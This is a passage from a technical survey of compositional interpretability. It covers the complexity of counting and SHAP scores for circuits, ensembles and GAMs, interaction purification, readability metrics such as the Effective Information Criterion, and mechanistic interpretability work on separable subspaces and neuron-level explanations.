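If each feature is present with probability 1/2, the part in brackets is true with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8. The conference therefore accepts a paper with probability 1/2 × 5/8 = 5/16. "Deep" occurs twice, but we can still add the probabilities of the two cases because they exclude each other.

Decision trees work the same way. A node that tests x means "(x and one branch) or (not x and the other branch)". The two cases can't both be true, and if the tree never tests x again further down, each "and" joins parts with disjoint variables. This is why counting is easy for decision trees, as Barceló and colleagues found, even though a variable may appear in many branches. Counting is hard for a linear classifier, even though each variable appears only once, because the classifier applies a step to the total.

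*A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2024) treats maximising and averaging as the same computation with different arithmetic. Multiplication works with both because, for non-negative numbers, c × (a + b) equals ca + cb, and c times the larger of a and b equals the larger of ca and cb. A program can therefore sum or maximise over the inputs of each part separately and then multiply the results. The paper lists applying a function to a circuit's output, which is Rule 1's operation, as a separate step with its own conditions. Rule 1 works for ranges but not for averages because, for a rising curve s, s of the larger of a and b is the larger of s(a) and s(b), but s(a + b) is generally not s(a) + s(b).

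Some nonlinear functions can be computed part by part if the circuit is deterministic. At most one term in each sum is then nonzero, so (a + b)² equals a² + b². Products can also be squared part by part, since (fg)² = f²g². *Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* (2023) lists powers, logarithms and the maximum as operations that are tractable for deterministic circuits and NP-complete or #P-hard otherwise.

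### Shapley values

SHAP, a popular method for explaining individual predictions, relies on averages to measure how much each feature contributed. It is based on the Shapley value from game theory. The calculation starts from the model's average output and fixes the features one at a time at their actual values, recording how much each step changes the average. A feature's score is the change recorded when it is fixed, averaged over all possible orders. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output.

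If a paper in the conference example has all four features, the circuit outputs 1. Its average output is 5/16, so the scores must add up to the difference, 11/16, or about 0.69. The definition gives scores of 0.43 for following the guidelines, 0.14 for the deep result, and 0.06 each for the framework and the applications.

Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that, for independent features, computing SHAP scores and computing the average output are equally hard, up to a polynomial amount of extra work. The scores are therefore easy to compute for linear regression and decision trees, and #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid units. Arenas and colleagues give a direct algorithm for circuits that are both deterministic and decomposable, and prove that the problem becomes #P-hard if a circuit lacks either property.

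Sampling may help less here. In a longer paper, *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) study formulas that join several "and" parts with "or". These are decomposable but not always deterministic. An efficient random method can estimate how many inputs satisfy such a formula to within a small percentage. Under widely believed assumptions, no such method exists for the formula's SHAP scores, and no efficient method can reliably tell which of two features has the higher score.

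In a GAM that predicts a number, a feature's score is its shape function's value minus that function's average. A GAM that gives a yes-or-no answer adds a step after the sum, and Bassan and colleagues prove that its scores are #P-hard to compute. This step applies a curve to a component with many inputs, which is the case where averages fail under Rule 1.

All of these easy cases assume independent features. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that dependence can make the problem hard even for a model that just outputs the value of one feature. If all the other features depend on that one, which is one of the simplest ways features can be linked, even deciding whether its SHAP score exceeds a given number is NP-hard.

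### When models vote

An ensemble combines several models by letting them vote, with equal or different weights. People often regard a single decision tree as readable and an ensemble of trees as a black box. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, studied how much harder it is to explain an ensemble's prediction than a single model's. They asked five questions about a prediction:

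- Does fixing a given set of features settle the prediction, whatever the values of the others?
- What is the smallest set of features that settles it?
- What is the smallest number of features one would have to change to alter it?
- If some features are fixed, what share of the possible values for the rest keeps the prediction the same?
- What is each feature's SHAP score?

Their results for features that are each 0 or 1 are as follows:

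| Question | One tree | Several trees | One linear model | Several linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do these features settle it? | easy | coNP-complete | easy | coNP-complete |
| Smallest set that settles it | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Smallest change that alters it | easy | NP-complete | easy | NP-complete |
| Share that keeps it the same | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
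| SHAP scores | easy | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

"Easy" means that the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the model. For a coNP-complete question, a counterexample is easy to check, but nobody knows an efficient way to confirm that none exists. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete questions would stay hard even for a program that could solve any NP-complete problem instantly. Neural networks are not in the table because a vote among neural networks is itself a neural network, so voting does not change the class of problem.

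An ensemble of small models can still be hard to explain. Take the four requirements from an earlier section, "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b". Suppose four small trees each check one requirement and vote yes if it holds, and three more trees always vote no. The ensemble outputs yes only if at least four of the seven trees vote yes, which requires an input that meets all four requirements. No such input exists, so the output is always no, and no variable has to be fixed to guarantee it. But each of the four trees can vote yes on its own, so finding this out requires checking whether all four requirements can hold together. With more variables and requirements, this check can be very hard.

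With linear models, two voters are enough to make it hard to tell whether an ensemble can ever say yes. Suppose four yes-or-no features have the weights 3, 5, 8 and 9. One model votes yes if the total is at least 15, the other votes yes if it is at most 15, and a tie counts as no, so the ensemble says yes only if the total is exactly 15. Each model can vote yes, but no selection of the four weights adds up to 15, so the ensemble always says no. In general, deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target is NP-complete, and Bassan and colleagues use this problem in their proof. The difficulty depends on large weights, because with two models and small whole-number weights, a program could list every pair of totals that can occur.

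A few decision trees are much easier to handle. Each input reaches one leaf in each tree, so a program can go through every combination of one leaf per tree, discard those that require conflicting values of a feature, and check how the trees vote in the rest. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each have a billion combinations, which is manageable, while 100 trees with eight leaves each have about 10⁹⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. Their analysis also suggests that this growth is unavoidable, because checking whether given features determine the prediction belongs to a class of problems for which nobody expects a fundamentally faster method.

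### Voters with disjoint features

In both of the hard examples, the voters use the same features. If no two voters share a feature, it is much easier to tell whether a set of features settles the prediction. The following argument extends Bassan and colleagues' method for GAMs from single features to groups of features, but the extension does not come from a published source.

Let v₁, …, v_k be the amounts that the voters contribute to the total, and suppose the ensemble says yes if the total is at least t. It currently says yes, and we want to know whether fixing the features in a set S guarantees this. For each voter i, let mᵢ be the lowest value that vᵢ can take while the features in S keep their current values. If the voters have disjoint features, the lowest possible total is

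m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k.

The total can't be lower than the sum of the minimums mᵢ, because no voter can contribute less than its own minimum. It can equal that sum, because each voter has a setting of its free features that gives mᵢ, and these settings can be combined into one input since no two voters share a feature. Fixing S therefore settles the prediction exactly when the sum of the minimums is at least t. If the ensemble's current prediction is no, the same argument works with maximums, and the prediction is settled when their sum is below t.

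For example, suppose three voters have weights 3, 2 and 2, all vote yes, and the ensemble needs a total of 4 to predict yes. Fixing S guarantees the first voter's vote but not the other two. If the voters have disjoint features, the lowest possible total is 3 + 0 + 0 = 3, so fixing S does not settle the prediction.

Now suppose the second and third voters both use income, which is not in S. The second votes yes if income is at least £30,000, and the third votes yes if it is at most £60,000. Either can vote no, but not both at once, so the lowest possible total is 5 and the prediction is settled, but the sum of the minimums is still 3. When voters share features, summing the minimums never wrongly reports that a prediction is settled, but it can miss cases where it is.

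When the voters use disjoint features, the question about the ensemble splits into finding each voter's minimum. This is easy for trees and linear models, so a coNP-complete problem becomes easy for ensembles of them. Finding the minimum remains hard if the voters are neural networks.

The smallest change that alters the prediction also becomes easy to find for trees and linear models. A program can find the fewest features that would change each voter's vote, then choose the group of voters that would alter the result with the fewest feature changes in total. This is a knapsack problem, in which one picks items by weight and value. Such problems can be hard, but a standard method solves this one quickly because each weight is a small number of features. The smallest set of features that settles the prediction can be found in a similar way for linear models. Finding it for trees remains hard,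 because the problem is NP-complete even for a single tree.

Disjoint variables don't always make questions about shares and averages easy. If the voters are trees with equal votes, a program can calculate the probability that each tree votes yes and combine these into the probability of each possible number of yes votes. With unequal weights, there may be too many possible totals to list. If each voter looks at only one feature, the ensemble is a single linear classifier, and counting is #P-complete even though no two voters share a feature.

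Deciding whether a feature in a GAM is redundant, meaning that changing it never alters the decision, stays hard for a different reason. Suppose five yes-or-no features add 3, 5, 8, 9 and 1 to a score, and the model says yes if the score is at least 16. The last feature is redundant because it matters only if the other four add up to exactly 15, which they never do. The range of their total doesn't show this, since it runs from 0 to 25 and includes 15. Bassan and colleagues prove that the question is coNP-complete for discrete features like these. If the first four features could vary continuously, their total could be any number between 0 and 25, and the ranges would be enough to show that the last feature matters.

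## Whether people find such models easier to understand

Rules 1 and 2 make a model's exact range easy to find, but this doesn't show that people understand the model. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar did not test their models on readers in 2024. Their argument rests on three assumptions:

- People understand a complex expression by splitting it into parts, understanding each part, and working out how the parts interact.
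- A person can understand any function of one variable from its plot.
- What a person knows about parts with disjoint variables carries over to the model that combines them.

If these are all true, a reader can start with the individual curves and work up to the whole model.

### Splitting a formula into parts

People can split a formula into parts that share variables. The surface area of a box with sides x, y and z is 2(xy + yz + xz). Most people would understand this by picturing three pairs of matching faces, even though each side length occurs in two of the three terms. An earlier section showed that xy + yz + xz has no single-use formula, so Rule 2 excludes the surface area. A model can therefore be readable without satisfying Rule 2.

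The formula x² + x is also easy to read, although as written it breaks Rule 2 because x occurs on both sides of the plus sign. Rule 1 allows the same function as a single curve, so the reader gets a plotted parabola instead of a short formula.

De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2023) make a similar comparison in *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science*. They suggest that f(x) + h(x)·g(x), whose tree has eight nodes, can be easier to reason about than f(g(h(x))), which has four. They use the example to criticise measures of size, but it also counts against the rules, because Rule 1 allows the nested formula, while the formula that may be easier to read breaks Rule 2 as written.

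### Understanding a curve from its plot

When Kacprzyk and van der Schaar fitted a GAM to the heated-water data, two of its three curves were very jagged. They write that this makes it difficult to gain insight into the heating process, but respond that much GAM research tacitly makes the same assumption about plots, and that one could tighten Rule 1 to allow only simple curves. They cite COGAM (2020), a kind of GAM that accounts for the complexity of its curves.

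Keeping each curve simple may not be enough, because simple curves can combine into a very complicated one. The curve s(x) = 4x(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying s twice gives two peaks, and each further application doubles the number, so ten applications give 512. Increasing x by less than 0.002 can then take the output from 0 to 1. Rule 1 allows this formula, and its range is easy to find because every step has the range [0, 1]. But a reader who understands s still can't tell at a glance whether the final output rises or falls at a given x.

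The definition of a transparent SHARE bans direct nesting, but one can get around the ban by adding a new input between curves:

s₁₀(… s₃(s₂(s₁(x₁) + x₂) + x₃) … + x₁₀).

This formula uses each of its ten inputs once and meets every condition for a transparent SHARE. If every curve is the hump above and x₂ to x₁₀ are all 0, the output again has 512 peaks as x₁ goes from 0 to 1. So following the rules does not guarantee a readable model either. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that many compositions can significantly increase the mental effort needed to understand a model.

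### Remembering the parts

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar address limited working memory by letting a reader combine two parts at a time. This works well for the range, which takes only two numbers per part. But to find where the output rises and falls, the reader needs a list of each part's turning points, and in the example above this list roughly doubles with every curve.

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar expect the models to be most useful in scientific research, where people have the time and attention for a thorough analysis. For example, in their heated-water model, they recognised the flat parts of the main curve as melting and boiling, and E/m as energy per gram. But they already knew the physics. Someone who didn't would see a curve with two unexplained flat stretches, so the example doesn't show how much the rules helped.

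### Overlapping terms in a GA2M

A GA2M with two inputs has the form

f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂).

The pairwise term f₁₂ shares an input with each of the single-variable terms, so the model breaks Rule 2. A reader has to study several terms together, and the terms are not unique. One can add any function of x₁ to f₁ and subtract it from f₁₂ without changing the model's predictions. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) show in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that plots of the same model can therefore suggest contradictory conclusions.

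They illustrate this with the logical operations "and" and "or". In medical terms, suppose a model gives a risk score of 1 to patients who take both drug A and drug B, and 0 to everyone else. The table shows three ways to write this model. Each sum lists the A, B and pairwise terms, in that order. The last column starts with a constant of 1/4.

| Drugs taken | Score | Harmless alone | Harmful alone | Purified |
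|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 + 1/4 |
| Only A | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 1 + 0 − 1 | 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 |
| Only B | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 + 1 − 1 | 1/4 − 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/4 |
| Both | 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 | 1 + 1 − 1 | 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 |

Each patient gets the same score from all three versions. But in the "harmless alone" version, the plot for drug A is flat, so A seems to have no effect of its own. In the "harmful alone" version, the plot shows A raising the score by 1, and the pairwise term seems to show that taking either drug protects the patient.

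### Purification

Lengerich and colleagues propose a standard "purified" version, in which the pairwise term contains only what the single-variable terms cannot represent. Every row and column of the pairwise term's table must therefore average zero, with each cell weighted by how common that combination of inputs is.

Their algorithm moves averages from one term to another. In the "harmless alone" version, the pairwise term is 1 for patients who take both drugs and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the pairwise term averages 1/2 among patients who take A, so the algorithm subtracts 1/2 from both cells for these patients and adds it to the term for A. It then does the same for B, where the remaining averages are 1/4 for patients who take B and −1/4 for those who don't. Finally, it moves the average of the term for A, which is 1/4, into the constant. This produces the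 last column of the table.

A single pass is enough when all combinations are equally common. In simulations with random weights, passes after the first changed little. Strongly linked inputs can require many more passes.

The result depends on the data as well as the model. If patients take the two drugs independently of each other, the purified effect of taking A equals the share of patients who take B, because A has an effect only in those patients. The same model would show an effect of 0.9 in a hospital where 90% of patients take B, and 0.1 in one where 10% do. Both figures are correct averages, but a reader needs to know which patients they describe.

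Lengerich and colleagues trained a model on house prices in California, with latitude and longitude among its inputs. Before purification, the heat map for those two inputs showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this error, which they traced to the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas.

They also studied models that predict whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. In a GA2M, purification hardly changed the curve for age but substantially changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test result involved in many interactions. This happened even though the training method fits the single-variable curves first to keep their effects out of the pairwise terms. Some purified curves were also less smooth because the pairwise terms had been hiding noise, so purification can make a curve more trustworthy but harder to read.

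Rule 2 avoids overlapping terms in another way. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, then x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ is already in purified form, and its two single-variable terms account for two thirds of the variance in the output. Rewritten so that each variable occurs only once, the formula becomes (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which no longer shows how much each input contributes on its own.

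Single-use formulas aren't unique either. In the earlier three-curve formula for torque, s₁(r) s₂(F) s₃(θ), the curve s₃ came out as an upside-down sine, and one of the other two curves sloped downwards to compensate. A reader who looked at either of these plots alone would get the direction of that variable's effect wrong. Readers have to check the signs of all the curves in a product together, even though the curves share no variables.

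### Asking an expert

Size is a poor guide to readability, so researchers in symbolic regression have started to look for better measures, such as expert ratings. In *SRBench++*, De Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2024) argue that size is only one of many factors that experts use to judge how interpretable a model is. They had symbolic regression programs predict COVID-19 cases, hospitalisations and deaths in New York state, and asked an infectious-disease expert to rate the best formula from each program.

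The expert rated the statement "I trust this model" from 1 to 5. As de Franca and colleagues describe in their earlier report on the competition, the expert saw the formula, plots of its predictions, the name of the program, and scores for accuracy and simplicity. The final ranking combined the expert's rating with both scores. The winning program, uDSR, produced a fairly simple linear model with one interaction.

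This measures trust more than understanding, since an expert may trust a formula because its predictions are accurate. It also relies on one person's judgement. De Franca and colleagues note that even an expert must first decide what counts as interpretable, and that comparing every pair of models quickly becomes impractical (ten models make 45 pairs).

### Measuring the difficulty of one task

Another approach is to measure how hard it is to use a formula for a specific task. In *Beyond Size-Based Metrics*, Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2025) chose working out how changing one input affects the output for all input values, which they call single-feature global perturbation analysis. Physicists do this when they say that doubling the distance between two charges cuts the force to a quarter, whatever the charges are. People who use risk scores do it when they ask how much one more year of age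 adds to a patient's score.

Their mathematical framework generalises these practices and measures how difficult a given formula is to analyse. A search program can use the measure to rank formulas or to exclude difficult ones. They also prove a reconstruction theorem, which they suggest could help in designing better search methods.

A formula can be easy to analyse in this way and still break Rule 2. In xy + yz + xz, raising x by 1 always adds y + z. The heated-water model obeys both rules, but the effect of adding one calorie per gram depends on the state of the water and is zero while the water is melting or boiling.

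In the thesis *Transparent machine learning for scientific modelling beyond closed-form equations*, Kacprzyk also proposes a method called direct semantic modelling. Scientists usually use a differential equation to describe a system that changes over time, then analyse the equation to find out how the system behaves. Direct semantic modelling instead outputs a description of the behaviour, which is meant to be easier to understand, check and edit.

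### The Effective Information Criterion

In *Beyond Accuracy and Complexity*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce the Effective Information Criterion (EIC), which measures how much a formula magnifies rounding errors. It is roughly the number of significant digits that a calculation loses at its worst step. They observe that well-known physical laws usually stay accurate when people calculate with only a few digits, as they once did with slide rules, while formulas from symbolic regression often don't.

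To compute the EIC, they assume that every operation in the expression tree introduces a small relative error of the same typical size. The error at a node, as a multiple of that size, is s, where

s² = 1 + κ₁²s₁² + κ₂²s₂².

The 1 stands for the new rounding error at this node. The values s₁ and s₂ are the errors of the components below it, and κ₁ and κ₂ are the percentage changes in the result when the corresponding component changes by 1%. For variables and constants, s is 1. The program averages s² over the data at each node, takes the square root, and finds the largest value in the tree. The EIC is the base-10 logarithm of that value.

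One of their examples is 10000x − 9999x, which equals x. Each product has s² = 3. A 1% change in either product changes the small difference between them by about 10,000%, so s is about 24,500 and the EIC is 4.4, compared with 0 for x itself. Interval arithmetic also overestimates the formula's range, giving [−9999, 10000] instead of [0, 1] when x is between 0 and 1.

But the EIC and Rule 2 often conflict. For positive x, the EIC of x² + x is below 0.4, even though x occurs twice. The formula x − y uses each variable once, but if x is 1,000 and y is 999, its EIC is about 3.2, because the subtraction cancels most of the digits. Cancellation raises the EIC whether or not the components share a variable.

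Yu and colleagues compared 133 known formulas, most of them from physics, with the formulas that 17 symbolic regression methods found for the same data. They ignored formulas that fitted poorly. The known formulas typically had an EIC below 1. PySR's formulas were about as short, but their average EIC was around 2, so they magnified rounding errors more than ten times as much.

### What readers preferred

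Yu and colleagues also tested whether people prefer formulas with a low EIC. They recruited 108 volunteers with a background in science or engineering and showed each ten pairs of formulas with one or two inputs. The formulas in a pair had nearly the same length and accuracy, but their EICs differed by at least 2, so one magnified rounding errors at least 100 times as much as the other. The volunteers saw a plot of each formula and chose the formula in each pair that they found more interpretable.

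Yu and colleagues collected 870 valid judgements, out of the 1,080 that 108 volunteers would make by judging ten pairs of formulas each. The volunteers chose the formula with the lower EIC in 69.8% of the valid judgements (95% confidence interval 67% to 73%). Agreement between volunteers was only fair, at 0.37 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The preference is clear, but the confidence interval is probably too narrow if it treats all 870 judgements as independent, because each volunteer made several. The study also covers only pairs with very different EICs. It measured which formula people preferred, not whether they could use it to answer a question correctly.

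It doesn't test Rule 2 either, because Yu and colleagues did not select the pairs by how often variables repeat. The formula that they present as an example of a sound structure is

9.3 + 0.37e^(0.98x) + 0.63x − x² + 5 cos x,

which uses x four times. They contrast it with an equally long formula that nests a cotangent inside two sines.

A direct test of Rule 2 would compare two ways of writing the same function. For example, one group of readers could get the original Doppler formula, in which v and c each occur twice, and another group could get the version that uses each variable once. Both groups would say what happens to the frequency as v rises, and the researchers would compare the groups' accuracy and response times.

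## Separable parts inside trained neural networks

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar fix the rules for combining parts before training starts. Researchers who study an already trained network have to find its parts first. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to break a network into interpretable components and work out what they do and how they interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this was long the main focus of Anthropic's interpretability team, but that over the past year the team has shifted towards work that could help AI safety within about 18 months.

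### Four ways for parts to be separate

The parts of a network can be separate in at least four senses:

- Disjoint input variables: no input affects both parts, as Rule 2 requires.
- Disjoint neurons: no neuron belongs to both parts.
- Independent subspaces: the parts use different directions in a layer's activations, which are the numbers that its neurons output. Each direction can involve every neuron.
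- Separate pieces of the weights: the layer's weights are a sum of simpler pieces, and each part is one piece.

The exactness theorem applies only to parts with disjoint input variables. To see why disjoint neurons are not enough, take two neurons with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(2 − x₁ − x₂).

Suppose the network uses h₁ for one task and h₂ for another. Setting h₁ to zero ruins the first task and leaves the second intact, and setting h₂ to zero does the reverse. Yet both neurons depend on both inputs, and h₁ + h₂ is always 2. Each neuron ranges over [0, 2], so if a later unit adds them, interval arithmetic gives [0, 4] instead of exactly 2. A researcher can remove either part without disturbing the other, but their values do not vary independently.

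Two quantities can occupy separate subspaces even when every neuron mixes them. If h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b, half the sum of the two neurons is a and half their difference is b. ReLU can break this separation. If a = 1 and b = 0, both neurons equal 1, ReLU leaves them unchanged, and half their sum is still 1. If a = 1 and b = 2, the neurons equal 3 and −1, ReLU turns the −1 into 0, and half the sum becomes 1.5, so the value recovered for a now depends on b. Storing a and b in disjoint sets of neurons avoids this problem because ReLU acts on each neuron alone.

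Suppose a layer has two neurons, h₁ = 2x + y and h₂ = x + 2y. Its weights can be split into two pieces. The first computes 1.5(x + y) and adds it to both neurons. The second computes 0.5(x − y), adds it to h₁ and subtracts it from h₂. Both pieces use both inputs and both neurons, but the second piece does nothing when x = y. Parameter decomposition methods look for pieces like these, only a few of which matter for any one input.

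### Testing for separable subspaces

Neuroscientists establish that two functions are separate by a double dissociation, in which damage to one brain region impairs the first function but spares the second, and damage to another region does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) applied this test to artificial networks in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They multiplied a layer's activations by a matrix and split the resulting numbers into three blocks, one for each of two functions and one for everything else.

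The matrix can be one of three kinds, each more general than the last. A permutation only reorders the neurons, so it separates the functions only if they use disjoint neurons. A rotation can also separate mixtures such as a + b and a − b. A general invertible matrix, with a limit on how much it can distort the space, can also separate directions that are not at right angles. For example, if h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b, no rotation separates a and b, but an invertible matrix can, because a = h₁ − h₂ and b = h₂.

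Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which feed their state back in at each step, on 11 tasks from cognitive science. They then compared two tasks that share no computation. In one, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. They set one block to zero at every time step and measured accuracy on both tasks. The table shows their double dissociation score, which accounts for both intended and collateral damage. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh is an S-shaped function.

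| How the parts are separated | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74% of the neurons specialised in one of the two tasks, against 30% in the tanh networks. A search for a better way to divide up the tanh neurons raised the score only to 0.08. Earlier researchers had concluded from the neurons that tanh networks lack modular structure, but a rotation is enough to reveal some. (For softplus, the general map scores slightly worse than the rotation even though it includes every rotation. The training makes each block sufficient for its task and does not maximise this score directly.)

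Saha and colleagues looked in image models for separate subspaces for content, such as the objects in a scene, and style, such as texture and colour. Each test image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. The researchers found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace, then divided the share of same-style neighbours in the style subspace by the share in the content subspace. A ratio of 1 means no separation. For Swin-Base, the ratio was 1.1 with a permutation, 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with a general linear map. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most of the other image models gave similar results, but the style subspace worked poorly in the ResNet family.

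The same pattern held for grammar and meaning in language models. In Pythia 410M, the grammar subspace was better than the meaning subspace at finding a sentence with the same grammatical structure. On a scale from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (the maximum), its advantage was 0.33 with a permutation, 0.85 with a rotation and 0.94 with a general map.

The evidence from the recurrent networks is stronger because Saha and colleagues removed a subspace from them and observed the effect on behaviour. In the image and language models, they tested only which examples lie close together. They suggest removing the content subspace from an image model to see whether the model stops recognising objects but can still judge textures. The two-neuron example shows that even a perfect double dissociation would not make the exactness theorem apply. The block for everything else can also contain information that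 both tasks use.

### Neurons with one main function

Other researchers argued in 2026 that single neurons are easier to understand than most of the field had thought. Many neurons respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network that has more concepts to represent than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few "features", each meant to stand for one concept.

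In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image model that much of the early evidence came from. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% were. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents this as a working hypothesis. For language models, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, where a pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation.

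Results from language models point the same way. Most language models are transformers, which alternate layers of ordinary neurons, called MLP layers, with attention layers, which move information between words. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) present neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

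In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two unrelated Johns, the Gospel writer and John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and in both cases it adds "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

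The neuron studies are compatible with the work of Saha and colleagues, who separated broad functions such as grammar and meaning, because a neuron that does one narrow thing, such as adding "John", can contribute to both grammar and meaning. For language models, Saha and colleagues also used a different unit, the output of a late layer averaged over all the words in a sentence, while the neuron studies examined neurons inside the MLP layers.

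The number of parts also makes them hard to combine. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word) in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The post then measures how many neurons 23 other open models need to keep the increase in error within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold. Even neurons with entirely different functions share their inputs, as in other fully connected layers.

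### Explanations that combine

Descriptions of a network's parts must combine into an explanation of what the whole network does. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) makes this a formal requirement. It distinguishes a model's syntax, which is a diagram of its components and their connections, from its semantics, which is what the components compute. Its framework, which uses category theory, requires that describing the components in the diagram and observing what the model computes give the same explanation.

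They argue that either route alone can mislead. Someone who observes only behaviour may give the same explanation for two models that work differently, and someone who only labels components may assign them functions they do not have. Besides agreement between the two routes, they require each description to be detailed enough to reconstruct the component from it with an error of at most ε, because a description such as "a mathematical function" is correct for any component but useless.

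Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, uses a similar definition, in which one can understand the whole by exploring a model's behaviour on small fragments. Duneau adds that a network can behave as if it combined parts by rules even if nobody can identify the parts inside it.

Among faithful explanations, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest, using the description length from the first section. They illustrate this with a small model that classifies animals and their colours from 64 input features. In the original diagram, a component f summarises 32 of the features, and both the animal output and the colour output use the summary. The colour output also uses the other 32 features directly. If removing the connection from f to the colour output leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, the diagram gets shorter:

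| Description of the model | Length |
|---|---|
| One large component | 2,096 bits |
| Both outputs use f | 1,824 bits |
| Only the animal output uses f | 1,744 bits |

In the shortest version, the two outputs depend on disjoint sets of 32 features, as Rule 2 requires. However, the method is not designed to make the sets disjoint. It removes a shared connection only if the model works without it and the description gets shorter.

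Researchers also face a trade-off in how closely an explanation must follow the original network. They will miss mechanisms spread over several components if they require every component to match its own description. But if only the final output has to match, a part of the explanation may correspond to nothing in the network.

### Few inputs or no shared inputs

Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem about compositional sparsity to argue that readable diagrams exist. A function is compositionally sparse if it can be built from pieces that each depend on only a few variables, and the number of pieces grows polynomially with the number of inputs. According to the theorem, every function that a computer can calculate efficiently has this property, and deep networks of polynomial size can approximate such functions efficiently.

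Compositional sparsity is much weaker than Rule 2 because it limits how many values a piece can use but lets any number of pieces use the same value. For example, the formula xy + yz + xz is as sparse as possible, since its three multiplications and two additions each take two inputs, but it has no single-use version.

Compositional sparsity does not make ranges easy to find either. The polynomials that encode logic puzzles, from an earlier section, are sums of terms that each depend on at most three variables, yet finding their exact range is NP-hard. A sparse diagram can therefore help a reader see how a network computes its output without letting them work out the output's range from the ranges of the pieces.

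### How errors grow

Gauderis and colleagues write that reconstructing every component necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is exactly true if ε, the tolerance for each component, is zero. Otherwise, small errors in the descriptions can grow as they pass through the network, so limiting each component's error does not by itself limit the total error.

Suppose a network applies L components one after another, and no component magnifies a difference between two inputs by more than a factor of K. Let e be the error in the explanation's value before a component. The component turns this into an error of at most Ke, and its own description adds at most ε. Starting from the correct input, the final error is therefore at most

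ε(1 + K + K² + … + K^(L−1)).

With ε = 0.01 and ten components, this limit is 0.1 if K is 1, but 10.23 if K is 2. The final error reaches exactly 10.23 if every component doubles its input but is described as doubling it and adding 0.01.

Disjoint variables do not prevent this growth, just as they did not stop errors in reading curves from adding up. If components share inputs, their worst errors may never occur together, so the true total error can be smaller than the bound.

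### Proving accuracy from an explanation

One way to test whether an explanation of the parts accounts for the whole network is to use it to prove something about the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers, each with a single attention layer, whose task was to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

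The model attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number it attends to. It scores the possible answers by adding this copied information to a small direct contribution from the last of the four numbers.

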